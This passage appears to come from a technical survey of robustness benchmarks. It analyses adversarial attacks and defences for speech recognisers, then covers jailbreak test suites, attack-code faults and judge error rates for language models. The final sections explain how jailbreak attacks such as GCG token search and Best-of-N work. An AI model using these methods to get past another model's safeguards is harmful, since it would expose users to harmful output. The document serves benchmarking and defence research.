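with the SNR set to 40, 30, 20 or 10 decibels. The paper's main text states the constraint as a maximum SNR, which would force the attacker to be loud, but the formula in the appendix is the right way round.

The utterance-agnostic attack builds one perturbation for all recordings. It adjusts the perturbation on a set of development recordings (500 for LibriSpeech) until enough of their transcripts are garbled. The tester then adds it to test recordings that the attack has never processed. Shah and colleagues consider this the more realistic threat, since an attacker could insert a fixed noise into a transcription service without knowing what anyone will say.

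### Two measures of damage

The basic robustness score is WER degradation (WERD), the rise in word error rate from clean speech $X$ to the same speech under scenario $s$:

$$\text{WERD}_s = \text{WER}(X_s) - \text{WER}(X).$$

Real dinner-party recordings have no clean version, so Speech Robust Bench uses the audiobook recordings in LibriSpeech as their English baseline. The score therefore includes the difference between dinner conversation and audiobook reading as well as the effect of the noise.

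Subtracting the clean WER also favours recognisers that were already inaccurate. In Spanish, the utterance-agnostic attack raises the WER of a small Wav2Vec 2.0 model from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent and that of OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 from 5.8 to 19.5 per cent. The Wav2Vec model looks more robust because its WER rises by 10.0 points rather than 13.7, even though its WER under attack is much higher. Attack success rate and accuracy under attack conflict in the same way for text classifiers, and the result under attack is again the more useful measure for a user who needs correct transcripts.

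To average over ordinary scenarios, Shah and colleagues divide each WERD by an estimate of how much the scenario degrades the sound:

$$\text{NWERD}_s = \frac{\text{WERD}_s}{\text{difficulty}_s}.$$

Speech Robust Bench calls this normalised WERD (NWERD) and gives it as a percentage. Errors on speech that still sounds good therefore count for more. Mild resampling has a difficulty of 14.4 and the heaviest white noise 100.9, so a five-point rise in WER gives an NWERD of 35 per cent for the first and 5 per cent for the second.

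The difficulty estimates come from two programs, PESQ and DNSMOS, that predict how listeners would rate a recording's quality. Their scores can differ widely. In the appendix to the 2024 version of the paper, speech slowed to 0.875 of its original speed scores 17.6 on DNSMOS and 85.7 on PESQ. The weights also depend on an arbitrary scale, because Shah and colleagues rescale the scores to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. On that scale, the heaviest white noise is seven times as difficult as mild resampling, but with a mean of 100 and the same standard deviation, it would be 2.3 times as difficult.

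Speech Robust Bench reports plain WERD for adversarial attacks, without normalising it by audio quality. Each recogniser gets its own perturbations, so the attacked audio has a different quality score for each, and dividing by that score would put each recogniser on a different scale. A recogniser's non-adversarial score of 13.0 and its adversarial score of 53.6 are therefore in different units, and only the order of the recognisers can be compared between the two sets of results.

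### Why the attacked recordings cannot be a fixed dataset

Shah and colleagues have published most of their altered recordings so others can test new recognisers on the same audio. They left out the altered TED talks, because TEDLIUM's licence forbids distributing derivatives, and the adversarial audio, because the attack has to be recomputed for each recogniser.

Recordings made to fool one recogniser may have almost no effect on another. Xie and colleagues trained an attack against Wav2Vec 2.0 and tested the resulting audio on Whisper-small, where it raised WER by an average of only a third of a percentage point, from about 4 per cent on clean audio. Three other attacks built without access to Whisper had little more effect. A benchmark that distributed this audio would make Whisper-small look nearly immune, but its WER rose by 71.1 points when Shah and colleagues attacked it directly on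 LibriSpeech. Their attack covers the whole recording and averages over four loudness levels, while Xie and colleagues perturb three seconds at 20 decibels, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

When laboratories recompute the attack, their scores are comparable only if they use the same attack code and settings. Two laboratories that run the search for different numbers of steps will get different scores for the same recogniser.

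### How the ranking changes

The table gives the main English results, in order of performance on ordinary corruptions. Lower is better in every column.

| Recogniser | Clean WER (%) | Ordinary corruptions (NWERD) | Utterance-agnostic attack (WERD) | Utterance-specific attack (WERD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0 | 13.0 | 6.2 | 53.6 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9 | 15.0 | 10.9 | 69.1 |
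| Whisper medium | 7.9 | 15.4 | 3.7 | 56.6 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 6.0 | 15.9 | 8.4 | 71.2 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0 | 17.5 | 14.8 | 61.7 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 7.7 | 33.5 | 7.0 | 41.0 |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4 | 33.5 | 13.9 | 36.8 |
| Whisper base | 9.6 | 33.6 | 2.7 | 88.5 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 9.7 | 42.4 | 16.6 | 31.1 |

Wav2Vec 2.0 large ranks last on ordinary corruptions, last under the utterance-agnostic attack and first under the utterance-specific attack. Whisper large-v2 ranks first, third and fourth on the same three tests. Shah and colleagues conclude that Wav2Vec models are the most robust to adversarial attacks, and that the models that handle ordinary noise best are mediocre against such attacks.

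The second conclusion is better supported than the first. Shah and colleagues average the adversarial figures over two datasets and also report them for each dataset separately. These are the WERDs under the utterance-specific attack.

| Recogniser | LibriSpeech | TEDLIUM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.6 | 63.6 | 53.6 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 44.3 | 17.9 | 31.1 |

Wav2Vec and Whisper are practically tied on the LibriSpeech audiobooks, where Whisper large-v2 has the lowest figure of any recogniser in the breakdown. Wav2Vec's entire lead comes from the TED talks in TEDLIUM. Shah and colleagues note that under attack, most Wav2Vec models do much better on TEDLIUM than on LibriSpeech, while Whisper does worse, but they do not explain why.

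One possible explanation is that the attack worked badly on the TEDLIUM recordings. White noise degrades Wav2Vec 2.0 large by about the same amount on both datasets, 28.2 on LibriSpeech and 24.7 on TEDLIUM, so TED talks do not seem to make the model generally more robust. (These figures are roughly comparable with plain WERD whether or not they are normalised, because heavy white noise has a difficulty close to 100.) On TEDLIUM, an attack with full access to the model therefore did less damage than random noise. This is possible because the noise was ten decibels louder at each severity level, but it is a weak result for an optimised attack. On LibriSpeech, the attack did far more damage than the noise, despite being quieter.

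Canary's score of 61.7 is for LibriSpeech alone, and the breakdown gives no utterance-specific result for the model on TEDLIUM. Comparing that score with Whisper large-v2's average of 53.6 understates the gap, which is 18 points on LibriSpeech.

Size has a clearer effect within the Whisper family. On LibriSpeech, the utterance-specific attack adds 96.7 points to the WER of Whisper base, 71.1 to small, 51.9 to medium and 43.6 to large-v2. Across all the recognisers, Shah and colleagues find that larger models tend to be more robust, while the amount of training data makes little difference. They suggest that smaller versions of Whisper hold up better under the utterance-agnostic attack. The TEDLIUM results support this, as WER rises by 1.3 points for Whisper tiny and 9.0 for large-v2. On LibriSpeech, however, it rises by 22.5 points for tiny and only 3.4 for large-v2.

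### What a single average hides

Shah and colleagues also average the results of the two attacks. Whisper base gets 2.7 under one and 88.5 under the other, for an average of 45.6. That average doesn't describe what any one attacker would achieve, because someone who has the recording and the model would use the utterance-specific attack, and someone who has to prepare a noise in advance can use only the other.

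Averaging over loudness also loses information. If one recogniser's WER rises by 30 points at all four levels, and another's rises by 60 at the two loudest and not at all at the two quietest, both score 30. But if the attack has to be faint to escape notice, only the second recogniser is safe. Shah and colleagues plot the results by severity, and a buyer would learn more from that plot than from the ranking.

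An average over ordinary corruptions can also depend heavily on a single category. In Spanish, Canary's average NWERD is 120.3, the worst of the six recognisers tested. Nearly all of that comes from accented speech, where its NWERD is 699.9. Without that category, its average would be 23.7, second best after Whisper large-v2. Canary's poor average is therefore fair for accented speakers but misleading for other users.

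Results can also differ between groups of speakers. On LibriSpeech, adversarial perturbations raised the WER of Whisper large-v2 significantly more for women than for men. The overall pattern is less consistent, since on average the recognisers made relatively more errors on women's speech in the English and Spanish audiobooks but on men's speech in TEDLIUM, Common Voice and the AMI meetings.

### Whether the attack is equally strong against every design

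The recognisers in the table turn sound into text in different ways. Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT predict letters for each short slice of audio. Their training loss, called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), adds up the probabilities of every way of lining up the correct letters with the slices. Whisper and Canary have a decoder that writes the transcript piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it.

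The utterance-specific attack maximises the loss each recogniser was trained on, but it may not be equally strong against every model. A higher loss does not always mean more wrong words, because the loss can keep rising on a word that is already wrong. If this happens more often with one design than another, more of the attack will be wasted on that design, and the recogniser will look more robust.

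WER can also exceed 100 per cent, because it counts inserted words. In Spanish, the attack raises Whisper base's WER from 14.8 to 174.3 per cent. Substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed 100 per cent, so at least 74 points must come from insertions. A recogniser that adds text nobody spoke can therefore score much worse than one that gets every word wrong but outputs the right number of words. Both transcripts are useless, and a score based on meaning might rate them the same.

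Before helping to design Speech Robust Bench, Bhiksha Raj tested several kinds of attack on several recognisers with Raphael Olivier. They found in *Recent Improvements of ASR Models in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) that the attacks' relative strengths varied considerably between architectures. They released their code as a software package, from which Speech Robust Bench takes both of its attacks. Later in 2022, in *There Is More Than One Kind of Robustness*, they showed that Whisper's resistance to noise did not extend to adversarial perturbations. At an SNR of 35 to 45 decibels, they could ruin its transcripts or make it write a sentence of their choice. Whisper's fall in the Speech Robust Bench ranking is consistent with this evidence, but Wav2Vec's rise is meaningful only if the attack was strong enough.

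In describing the utterance-specific attack, Shah and colleagues do not say how many steps it used or show that more steps would have left the results unchanged. A low WERD may therefore reflect only a weak search.

### Attackers who hear all, part or none of the utterance

An attacker who wants to disrupt recognition of live speech must act before the speaker finishes. Xie and colleagues compare attacks that differ in how much of the utterance the attacker has heard. Their 2026 study targets Wav2Vec 2.0 and also tests HuBERT and Whisper-small, so its recognisers are no newer than those in Speech Robust Bench.

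An attacker who can't hear any of the speech has to use a fixed perturbation, prepared in advance. A streaming attacker hears the opening of the utterance and uses a trained network, the generator, to produce a perturbation for what comes next. Xie and colleagues propose a version that also transcribes the opening and uses a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how the sentence will continue, so the generator works from both the sound and the text. With the finished recording, an attacker can run PGD, which is too late for live use but serves as a reference.

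These are the WERs on LibriSpeech at 20 decibels when the streaming attacker hears one second of audio. The delay is the time between the end of that second and the start of the three-second target window.

| Attack | Heard by the attacker | WER, no delay (%) | WER, one-second delay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Fixed perturbation | Nothing | 17.37 | 17.21 |
| Streaming, sound only | First second | 15.15 | 14.52 |
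| Streaming, sound and predicted text | First second | 35.63 | 18.89 |
| Offline PGD | Whole utterance | 17.01 | 14.58 |

The WER of 35.63 per cent applies only if the attack takes no time to compute. On the researchers' hardware, the computation took between 564 and 729 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent on the language model. With a delay of one second, which is long enough for the computation, the WER is 18.89 per cent, only 1.7 points above that of the fixed perturbation. A faster language model would shorten the delay, but the live attack that Xie and colleagues measured produces a WER much closer to 18.89 per cent than to 35.63 per cent.

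Several of Xie and colleagues' results do not fit their argument that attacks get stronger as the attacker gets more information. When they replaced the language model's prediction with the recogniser's transcript of the words spoken in the target window, the WER with no delay fell from 35.63 to 23.53 per cent. They accept that the benefit of the text does not depend on the prediction being right. With a half-second delay, the streaming attack that used sound alone did better than the one that also used text, with a WER of 19.57 per cent against 16.26 per cent.

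Some of this variation may come from training. Every combination of opening and delay needs its own generator, and Xie and colleagues trained with a fixed random seed. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test utterances but not for differences between training runs. One of the other generator designs they tested, given a two-second opening, reached 20.86 per cent with a half-second delay and 28.28 per cent with a one-second delay, although the longer delay should have made the attack harder. The 35.63 per cent is the highest of twelve results for the proposed design, so it may be partly due to luck.

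### A ceiling that was too low

In the table's strangest result, an attacker who heard one second of the recording did twice as much damage as one who had all of it and the correct transcript. Xie and colleagues call PGD a reference ceiling and say the language model makes up for the missing information.

The two attacks had the same three-second window and 20-decibel limit, so PGD could have produced every perturbation that the streaming attack did, apart from tiny differences in how the researchers added it to the audio. An attacker with full information and an ideal search would therefore reach a WER of at least 35.63 per cent on these recordings. PGD reached 17.01 per cent because its search was poor. It ran for 40 steps on each utterance, whereas the streaming generator had about 28,500 training steps to learn what kinds of sound disrupt this recogniser. The extra information may have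 helped the streaming attack, but this comparison cannot show that it made up for not hearing the rest of the utterance.

PGD did not clearly outperform the fixed perturbation either. Averaged over the four lengths of opening with no delay, PGD gave 14.2 per cent and the fixed perturbation 13.8 per cent. This comparison is less reliable because the appendix says the fixed perturbation was repeated to match the utterance's length, so it may have covered more than three seconds.

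Like any attack, PGD gives only a lower bound on the possible damage. A tester could tighten that bound by running PGD until the WER stops rising and by trying several starting points, including the streaming attack's own perturbation.

The same applies to the ranking in Speech Robust Bench, where Wav2Vec 2.0 large comes first because of its low score under PGD. In the streaming study, which used a related Wav2Vec model, 40 steps of PGD did less than half the damage of another attack within the same limits. Wav2Vec's lead over Whisper may therefore be due more to the weakness of PGD than to the robustness of the model. Repeating Shah and colleagues' test with a stronger search, especially on the TED talks, would help show whether it is.

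## Armory and the choice of score for a defended speech recogniser

Speech Robust Bench tests recognisers without defences. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded Armory, a software testbed that also tests recognisers with defences. Armory's developers published results for an older recogniser, DeepSpeech 2, with and without a defence. The defence makes the recogniser look worse in one of their tables and better in another.

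Armory came out of a DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). According to DARPA's web page for the programme, *GARD*, defences tended to work only against particular attacks and were often evaluated with simple measures that might have little to do with security. Researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research built the programme's tools, which DARPA (2021) announced in December. Armory takes many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library that began outside the programme. Google Research added a collection of defences with known flaws for researchers to practise finding.

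### What one harness shared

Every test in Armory's code repository has a configuration file with the same fields, whatever the task. These fields specify the dataset, model, attack, defence, scores and the software container that runs the test. A researcher can change only the defence, and another laboratory can repeat the test from the same file.

What goes into those fields depends on the task. These are four examples from the 2021 edition of Armory's *Scenarios*, part of the documentation.

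| Task | Limit on the attacker | Main scores | Baseline defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | SNR above 20 decibels | WER, SNR | MP3 compression |
| Finding objects in satellite images | Patch under 100 by 100 pixels | Average precision, patch size | JPEG compression |
| Classifying radar and optical images | Patch under 15% of the image | Accuracy, patch size | JPEG compression |
| Classifying video | No change that looks suspicious at a glance | Accuracy, attack budget | Video compression |

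The common format makes tests repeatable within a task but doesn't make scores comparable between tasks. The documented scenarios cover images, video and audio, and none tests a text classifier or a language model.

All four baseline defences compress the input, which can remove the faint detail that many perturbations rely on. The benefit depends heavily on the attack. Compression raised accuracy on video from 0 to 81 per cent under the mildest version of one attack, but accuracy fell from 2 to 1 per cent under a patch attack. On the radar and optical images, accuracy under attack was zero with or without compression.

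As GARD neared its end, the developers moved their work to a successor, Armory-library, and announced that they would archive the original repository in 2024. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the original's last change in January 2024 and the successor's latest recorded change in July 2025. ART remains in use, for example in HEART, a newer testing library whose guide *How To Apply JPEG Compression Defense* imports ART's attacks and defences. The speech results go no further than DeepSpeech 2, and the entry for the newer recogniser HuBERT is still marked "Coming soon".

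### MP3 compression when the attacker wants any error

Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* reports the results but labels the relevant columns only as "defended". The 2021 edition of the scenario documentation names MP3 compression as the baseline defence directly above the first results table, and the repository's software requirements include a package for "ART mp3 defense". Neither table gives the bit rate, which determines how much sound the compression removes.

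The table below gives the WER against what the speaker actually said, in per cent.

| Attack | SNR (dB) | Utterances | Undefended | With MP3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,000 | 10 | 13 |
| Kenansville, untargeted | 20 | 1,000 | 27 | 36 |
| Kenansville, untargeted | 30 | 1,000 | 11 | 17 |
| Kenansville, untargeted | 40 | 1,000 | 10 | 13 |
| PGD, untargeted | 20 | 100 | 46 | 53 |
| PGD, untargeted | 30 | 100 | 46 | 50 |
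| PGD, untargeted | 40 | 100 | 33 | 36 |
| PGD, targeted | 20 | 100 | 103 | 101 |
| PGD, targeted | 30 | 100 | 102 | 99 |
| PGD, targeted | 40 | 100 | 88 | 84 |

Compression adds three points to the WER on clean speech and never lowers the WER under an untargeted attack. At 40 decibels, it adds the same three points under attack, so it neither blocks the attack nor makes it worse. At 20 decibels, it adds seven points under PGD and nine under Kenansville.

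The Kenansville attack splits speech into its component frequencies and removes the weakest ones. Compression cannot restore them and discards more of the sound, which may be why the two together do more damage than either alone.

The PGD comparison is weaker evidence, because the untargeted attack was poor. At 20 decibels it reached a WER of 46 per cent, while the targeted attack reached 103 per cent within the same limit. An untargeted attacker could have used the targeted attack's perturbations, so the worst case for the undefended recogniser is at least about 103 per cent. The untargeted attack also did no better at 20 decibels than at 30, although the limit allowed ten times as much energy. Xie and colleagues' 40 steps of PGD had the same problem. A stronger attack might defeat both versions of the recogniser and leave little difference between them.

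In the targeted rows, the attacker tried to make the recogniser output a random sentence of about the same length as the original. Here compression lowers the WER by two to four points, even though the recogniser, the score and the version of Armory are the same as in the untargeted rows. The change is too small to help a user, since a transcript with a WER of 84 per cent is almost as useless as one with 88 per cent.

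Some of compression's apparent protection could also come from gradient masking, since an attacker can't easily compute a gradient through an MP3 encoder. In the default remedy described in Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.preprocessor*, the attack runs the real defence to get the model's output, then calculates the gradient as if the defence had left the input unchanged. The speech tables don't show whether the attacks used this remedy or reused audio built for the undefended recogniser. The developers reused the undefended model's attacks for one image task. For speech, a footnote attributes some missing results to an incompatibility between the attack and the defence. Replaying stored audio should not have caused that incompatibility, so the attacks probably ran through the compression step.

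### When a low word error rate is bad news

For every targeted attack, Armory calculates the transcript's WER against both what the speaker said (truth-based) and the sentence the attacker wanted (target-based). The defender wants the truth-based score to be low and the target-based score to be high. Armory's *Measurement Overview* treats the truth-based score as a measure of the defence and the target-based score as a measure of the attack.

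The published tables give only one WER per row, which is a problem for another targeted attack, Imperceptible ASR. It first searches for a perturbation that makes the recogniser output the chosen sentence, then reshapes the perturbation so that the speech masks it. These are its results on 320 utterances without a defence.

| Steps in the first stage | WER under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 63 |
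| 200 | 20 |
| 400 | 11 |

The recogniser's word error rate (WER) on clean speech is 10 per cent. If the WERs under attack were measured against the true transcript, the attack would get weaker as it ran for longer and would have almost no effect after 400 steps. If they are measured against the attacker's target sentence, the longest attack makes the recogniser output nearly every word of that sentence.

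The target-based reading is much more plausible. The footnote that explains truth-based scoring applies to the targeted PGD rows, not these. The pattern also matches results in *Hear No Evil* (Das and Chau, 2022), which used ART's targeted PGD and explicitly reported target-based WER. For a CTC-only recogniser, that WER fell from 37.5 per cent after 500 steps to 7.1 per cent after 2,000. Armory's developers don't state which sentence they used to score the Imperceptible rows, so a reader who compares the 11 per cent with the 10 per cent for clean speech could mistake a nearly total failure for robustness.

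File names can cause similar mistakes. In the repository, a shortcut called `asr_librispeech_targeted.json` leads to the configuration for an untargeted attack.

Neither the target-based nor the truth-based word error rate (WER) is enough alone. A high target-based WER shows that the attacker did not get the chosen sentence, but the transcript may still be useless. If the truth-based WER is also high, the defence has blocked the attacker's sentence without recovering what the speaker said. That may be acceptable for a voice assistant that would otherwise carry out the attacker's command, but it doesn't help someone who needs the minutes of a meeting.

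### Scoring what the transcript means

Both WERs can be low if the attacker's target sentence is close to the original. Armory's example is a speaker who says "he is a good person" and an attacker who wants "good" changed to "bad". If the attack succeeds, the target-based WER is zero and the truth-based WER is only 20 per cent, because one word in five is wrong. The 2022 edition of Armory's *Scenarios* lists reversing the meaning while keeping the WER low as a separate attacker goal, called contradiction.

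Armory measures it using entailment, the relation that the SciTail dataset tests in text classifiers. A language model compares the transcript with the correct sentence and classifies the pair by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The second table of DeepSpeech 2 results gives this score, as percentages of transcripts, for a targeted PGD attack of 500 steps on 100 utterances.

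| SNR (dB) | Entailment, undefended | Entailment, with MP3 | Contradiction, undefended | Contradiction, with MP3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95 | 93 | 5 | 7 |
| 40 | 43 | 66 | 53 | 34 |
| 30 | 4 | 19 | 95 | 79 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 98 | 96 |

At 40 decibels, compression raises the share of transcripts that keep the original meaning from 43 to 66 per cent. This is plausible because a targeted attacker needs a few particular words, and a faint perturbation must survive compression almost intact to produce them. An untargeted attacker benefits from any error, including those compression causes.

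The gain disappears as the attack gets louder. GARD's limit for speech allowed attacks down to about 20 decibels, where only 2 per cent of the defended transcripts keep their meaning. Either table is therefore reason enough to reject MP3 compression if the attacker is expected to go to that limit. The defence is useful only if the attacker has to stay much quieter.

The two tables can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the score, because the first used version 0.13.3 of Armory and the second used version 0.15.2, and the attackers had different goals. An untargeted attack that produces nonsense might do badly on entailment too. A tester could isolate the effect of the score by applying both measures to the same transcripts. This would require no new attack, because Armory's configuration files accept a list of scores. The tables show that "MP3 compression improves robustness" is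 not a meaningful claim until somebody states the attacker's goal, the loudness and the measure.

Entailment has its own weaknesses. Five per cent of transcripts count as contradictions even without an attack, either because the recogniser made a serious error or because the language model misjudged a harmless one. The score may also overlook missing information. "The meeting is off" follows from "the Tuesday meeting is off", so a score based only on whether the transcript follows from the original would not penalise the omission of "Tuesday".

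### How far 100 utterances can settle the matter

For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ utterances, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 100 utterances, the standard error is 5.0 points for an entailment rate of 43 per cent and 4.7 points for 66 per cent. If the two samples were independent, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{5.0^2 + 4.7^2}$, or 6.9 points, and the gain of 23 points would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 36 points.

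The defended and undefended tests probably used the same utterances. If so, the standard error of the gain depends on how many transcripts improved and how many got worse, but Armory's tables give only the totals. In the least favourable case consistent with those totals, 57 transcripts improved and 34 got worse, which gives a standard error of 9.3 points. The gain is still about two and a half times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although its size is uncertain.

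Word error rate (WER) is harder to assess because errors cluster. A recogniser that gets one word wrong often gets nearby words wrong too, so 100 utterances of twenty words contain much less information than 2,000 independent words. Treating the change in each utterance's WER as one observation is safer. If those changes have a standard deviation of $s$ across $n$ utterances, their mean has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$.

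By this measure, the seven-point rise under untargeted PGD is significant at the 5 per cent level only if $s$ is below $7 \times \sqrt{100}/1.96$, or 36 points. That is possible, but the tables do not report $s$. The four-point fall under targeted PGD at 40 decibels may well be chance, since it is significant only if $s$ is below 20 points. The nine-point rise under Kenansville is much more secure because it comes from 1,000 utterances, and it would be significant even if $s$ were 140 points. The Kenansville rows are therefore the best evidence that compression harms this recogniser under attack.

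### Other defences and attacks that adapt to them

Some defences transform the audio before recognition by compressing it to MP3, filtering it, or running it through a network that removes noise. They work with an existing recogniser, but Das and Chau point out that they add computation every time someone uses it. Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues (2023) note in *Mel frequency spectral domain defenses against adversarial attacks on speech recognition systems* that many speech defences simply adapt ideas developed for images. Their method adds noise to a representation of the speech's frequencies and then rebuilds the audio from it.

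A related approach transcribes several noisy copies of the audio and takes a vote on the results. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) adapts randomised smoothing from classifiers to speech. Whole transcripts rarely match exactly, so the method combines them with ROVER. It also cleans up the noisy audio to limit the loss of accuracy.

Detection leaves the recogniser unchanged and tries to reject attacked audio. One way is to transcribe a recording before and after a mild transformation and raise an alarm if the transcripts differ a lot. This relies on targeted perturbations being fragile, which is also why MP3 compression helps at 40 decibels. An evaluation of a detector also needs to report its false-alarm rate, because transcripts of ordinary noisy speech can be unstable too.

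Adversarial training takes a lot of computation for speech because the developer has to keep generating new attacked recordings to train on. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, tested a substitute that needs less computation, training with ordinary background noise, echo and changes of speed. On one recogniser, it lowered a targeted attack's success rate on 300 utterances from 88.3 to 74.0 per cent. On another, the attack succeeded every time with or without the extra training.

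Each of these defences needs to be tested against an attacker who takes it into account. In a simple image example from Armory's tutorials, the defended model rounds each pixel value, which leaves no usable gradient. The attacker therefore computes the perturbation on a copy of the model without the rounding and uses it against the defended model. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing* reports that adaptive attacks partly broke simpler speech defences, but that its own strongest version withstood all the attacks that used inaudible noise.

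Das and Chau give detailed numbers for a defence built into training. Their recogniser has a shared network that feeds two ways of producing a transcript, CTC and a decoder. They also trained the shared network to tell American from Indian accents, hoping it would learn features that are harder to manipulate. They ran targeted PGD separately against each version of the recogniser, using the loss for the outputs that version transcribed with. This is a modest form of adaptive attack, since it optimises against the defended model but uses a standard method. The table gives the target-based WER in per cent, so higher is better for the defender.

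| Steps | CTC alone | Decoder alone | Trained on all three, decoder transcribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 37.5 | 93.4 | 100.7 |
| 1,000 | 15.2 | 72.3 | 85.1 |
| 1,500 | 9.0 | 57.6 | 73.7 |
| 2,000 | 7.1 | 49.8 | 67.0 |

After 500 steps, the defended recogniser seems almost immune. By 2,000 steps, its target-based WER has fallen by a third and is still dropping, so the attacker would probably get more of the target sentence with more computing time. The defence still keeps a 17-point lead over the decoder alone.

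The choice of output matters even more. In a version trained on CTC and the decoder without the accent task, the target-based WER after 2,000 steps was 63.3 per cent when only the decoder produced the transcript. When CTC contributed half of the score, the WER fell to 20.4 per cent, because the attack could exploit CTC, the weaker output. An attack aimed only at the decoder could have missed this weakness.

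## Jailbreak test suites for language models and the code and judges behind them

Tests of text classifiers and speech recognisers compare the model's output with a known correct label or transcript. A jailbreak benchmark relies on a judge instead. The tester takes a list of harmful requests, runs each through one or more attacks, sends the results to the model and has the judge decide which answers are harmful. A fault in the list, the attack code or the judge changes the attack success rate even if the model stays the same.

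Two benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern for later work. HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, tested 18 attack methods on 33 language models and included a classifier to judge the answers. JailbreakBench, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, is smaller, with 100 harmful requests in ten categories, and is designed mainly to make results repeatable. It fixes the threat models and scoring settings and has a public store of attack artefacts (records of attacked prompts and how they were made). Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) note in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that JailbreakBench makes open release a condition of submission.

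Stored prompts let another laboratory test a new defence without repeating a compute-heavy search for attacks. They are only a first check, though, because they are a static attack, fixed before anyone saw the defence. Open defence code is more useful because it lets others adapt their attacks to the defence, as Nasr and colleagues did.

A drawback of openness is that developers can train their models on public requests and tune them to public judges. MLCommons, a consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks, therefore keeps its attacks, attacked prompts and judge settings secret from everyone except approved reviewers. This secrecy makes its benchmark harder to game but stops outsiders from looking for faults in the code.

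### Faults in the attack code

*AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich that reimplements twelve published attacks. While building it, the researchers found errors in how existing tools handle tokens, chat templates and batches of prompts, and such errors can have large effects.

The token error affects attacks such as GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens to add to a request. The search chooses tokens directly, but the user of a hosted model can only type text. If the search chooses the tokens "car" and "pet", the tokenizer may merge them into one token, "carpet", when somebody types them. The model then receives a different input from the one the attack tested. Older tools checked for this by converting the added string to text and back to tokens, but they didn't check where the string meets the request or the surrounding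 template, and merges happen there too.

AdversariaLLM filters candidate prompts by checking the whole conversation at once. Across 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, this raised the share of rejected candidates from 54.7 to 56.4 per cent. The average increase is small, but in some cases up to 15 per cent of the candidates that had passed the older filters were impossible to type.

A chat template marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends in the model's input. Some widely used versions differ from the developer's own or lack the correct end-of-turn marker. A model that learned to refuse under one template or set of standing instructions may refuse less under another. Some templates also insert the current date, so the same test can give different results on different days.

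The batching error arises when testers save time by running prompts of different lengths together. Even if the model always picks the most probable next token, its answers can differ from those it gives when the prompts are run one at a time. Across six models, the standard code matched the one-at-a-time answer for an average of 22 tokens before diverging, and AdversariaLLM's code matched it for about 55. Much of that gain comes from one model on which the standard code diverged almost immediately. Without that model, the averages would be 26 and 44. On another model, Phi-3, AdversariaLLM's code did slightly worse than the standard code.

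*AdversariaLLM* reports that correcting the handling of tokens raised the attack success rate by "up to 28%" on some models, with the same model weights, requests and attack algorithm. The paper does not specify whether this increase is relative or in percentage points. It is probably in points, because the same passage describes a rise in rejected candidates from 54.7 to 56.4 per cent as "2% more", which is correct only in points. An increase of 28 points would take a success rate of 40 per cent to 68 per cent, whereas a relative increase would take it to 51 per cent. The paper's plotted example is GCG against Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023.

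On either reading, faulty attack code can make a defence look much stronger than it is.

AdversariaLLM also records the attack budget in queries, elapsed time and computation, and separates the effort of finding a prompt from the effort of sampling answers to it. GCG spends most of its budget on the search, whereas most of the effort in Best-of-N, which makes many small random changes to a request, goes to sampling. The toolbox treats the defence as part of the model, so it does not directly support defences that developers add around a model, such as input filters.

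Its companion package, JudgeZoo, implements 13 judges from earlier work. Eight are models trained for judging, four are instructions for a general-purpose model, and one is a filter for false positives. Researchers can use JudgeZoo to score new answers the same way as in an older paper, and it warns them when a setting differs from the original. This makes scores comparable but doesn't establish which judge is right.

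### How a good judge can inflate a low score

Judge errors matter most when a defence works well. In an invented example, a defended model gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are harmful. The judge flags 90 per cent of the harmful answers and 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Judged harmful | Judged harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Really harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
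| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The judge classifies 95 per cent of the answers correctly, but the reported attack success rate is 6.7 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent. Of the 67 answers counted as successes, 49, or nearly three quarters, are false positives.

Write $p$ for the true attack success rate, $t$ for the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and $f$ for the share of harmless answers that it flags. The reported rate $q$ is

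$$q = pt + (1-p)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}.$$

If the same model without the defence gives harmful answers 40 per cent of the time, the reported rate is $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.05$, or 39 per cent, which is close to the true rate. The defence reduces harmful answers by a factor of twenty, but the reported rate falls by a factor of less than six. Even a perfect defence would have a reported rate of 5 per cent with this judge.

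The second formula corrects the reported rate only if someone has measured $t$ and $f$ on answers like those in the test. MLCommons measured its judge against human labels, and the results show that this condition can fail badly.

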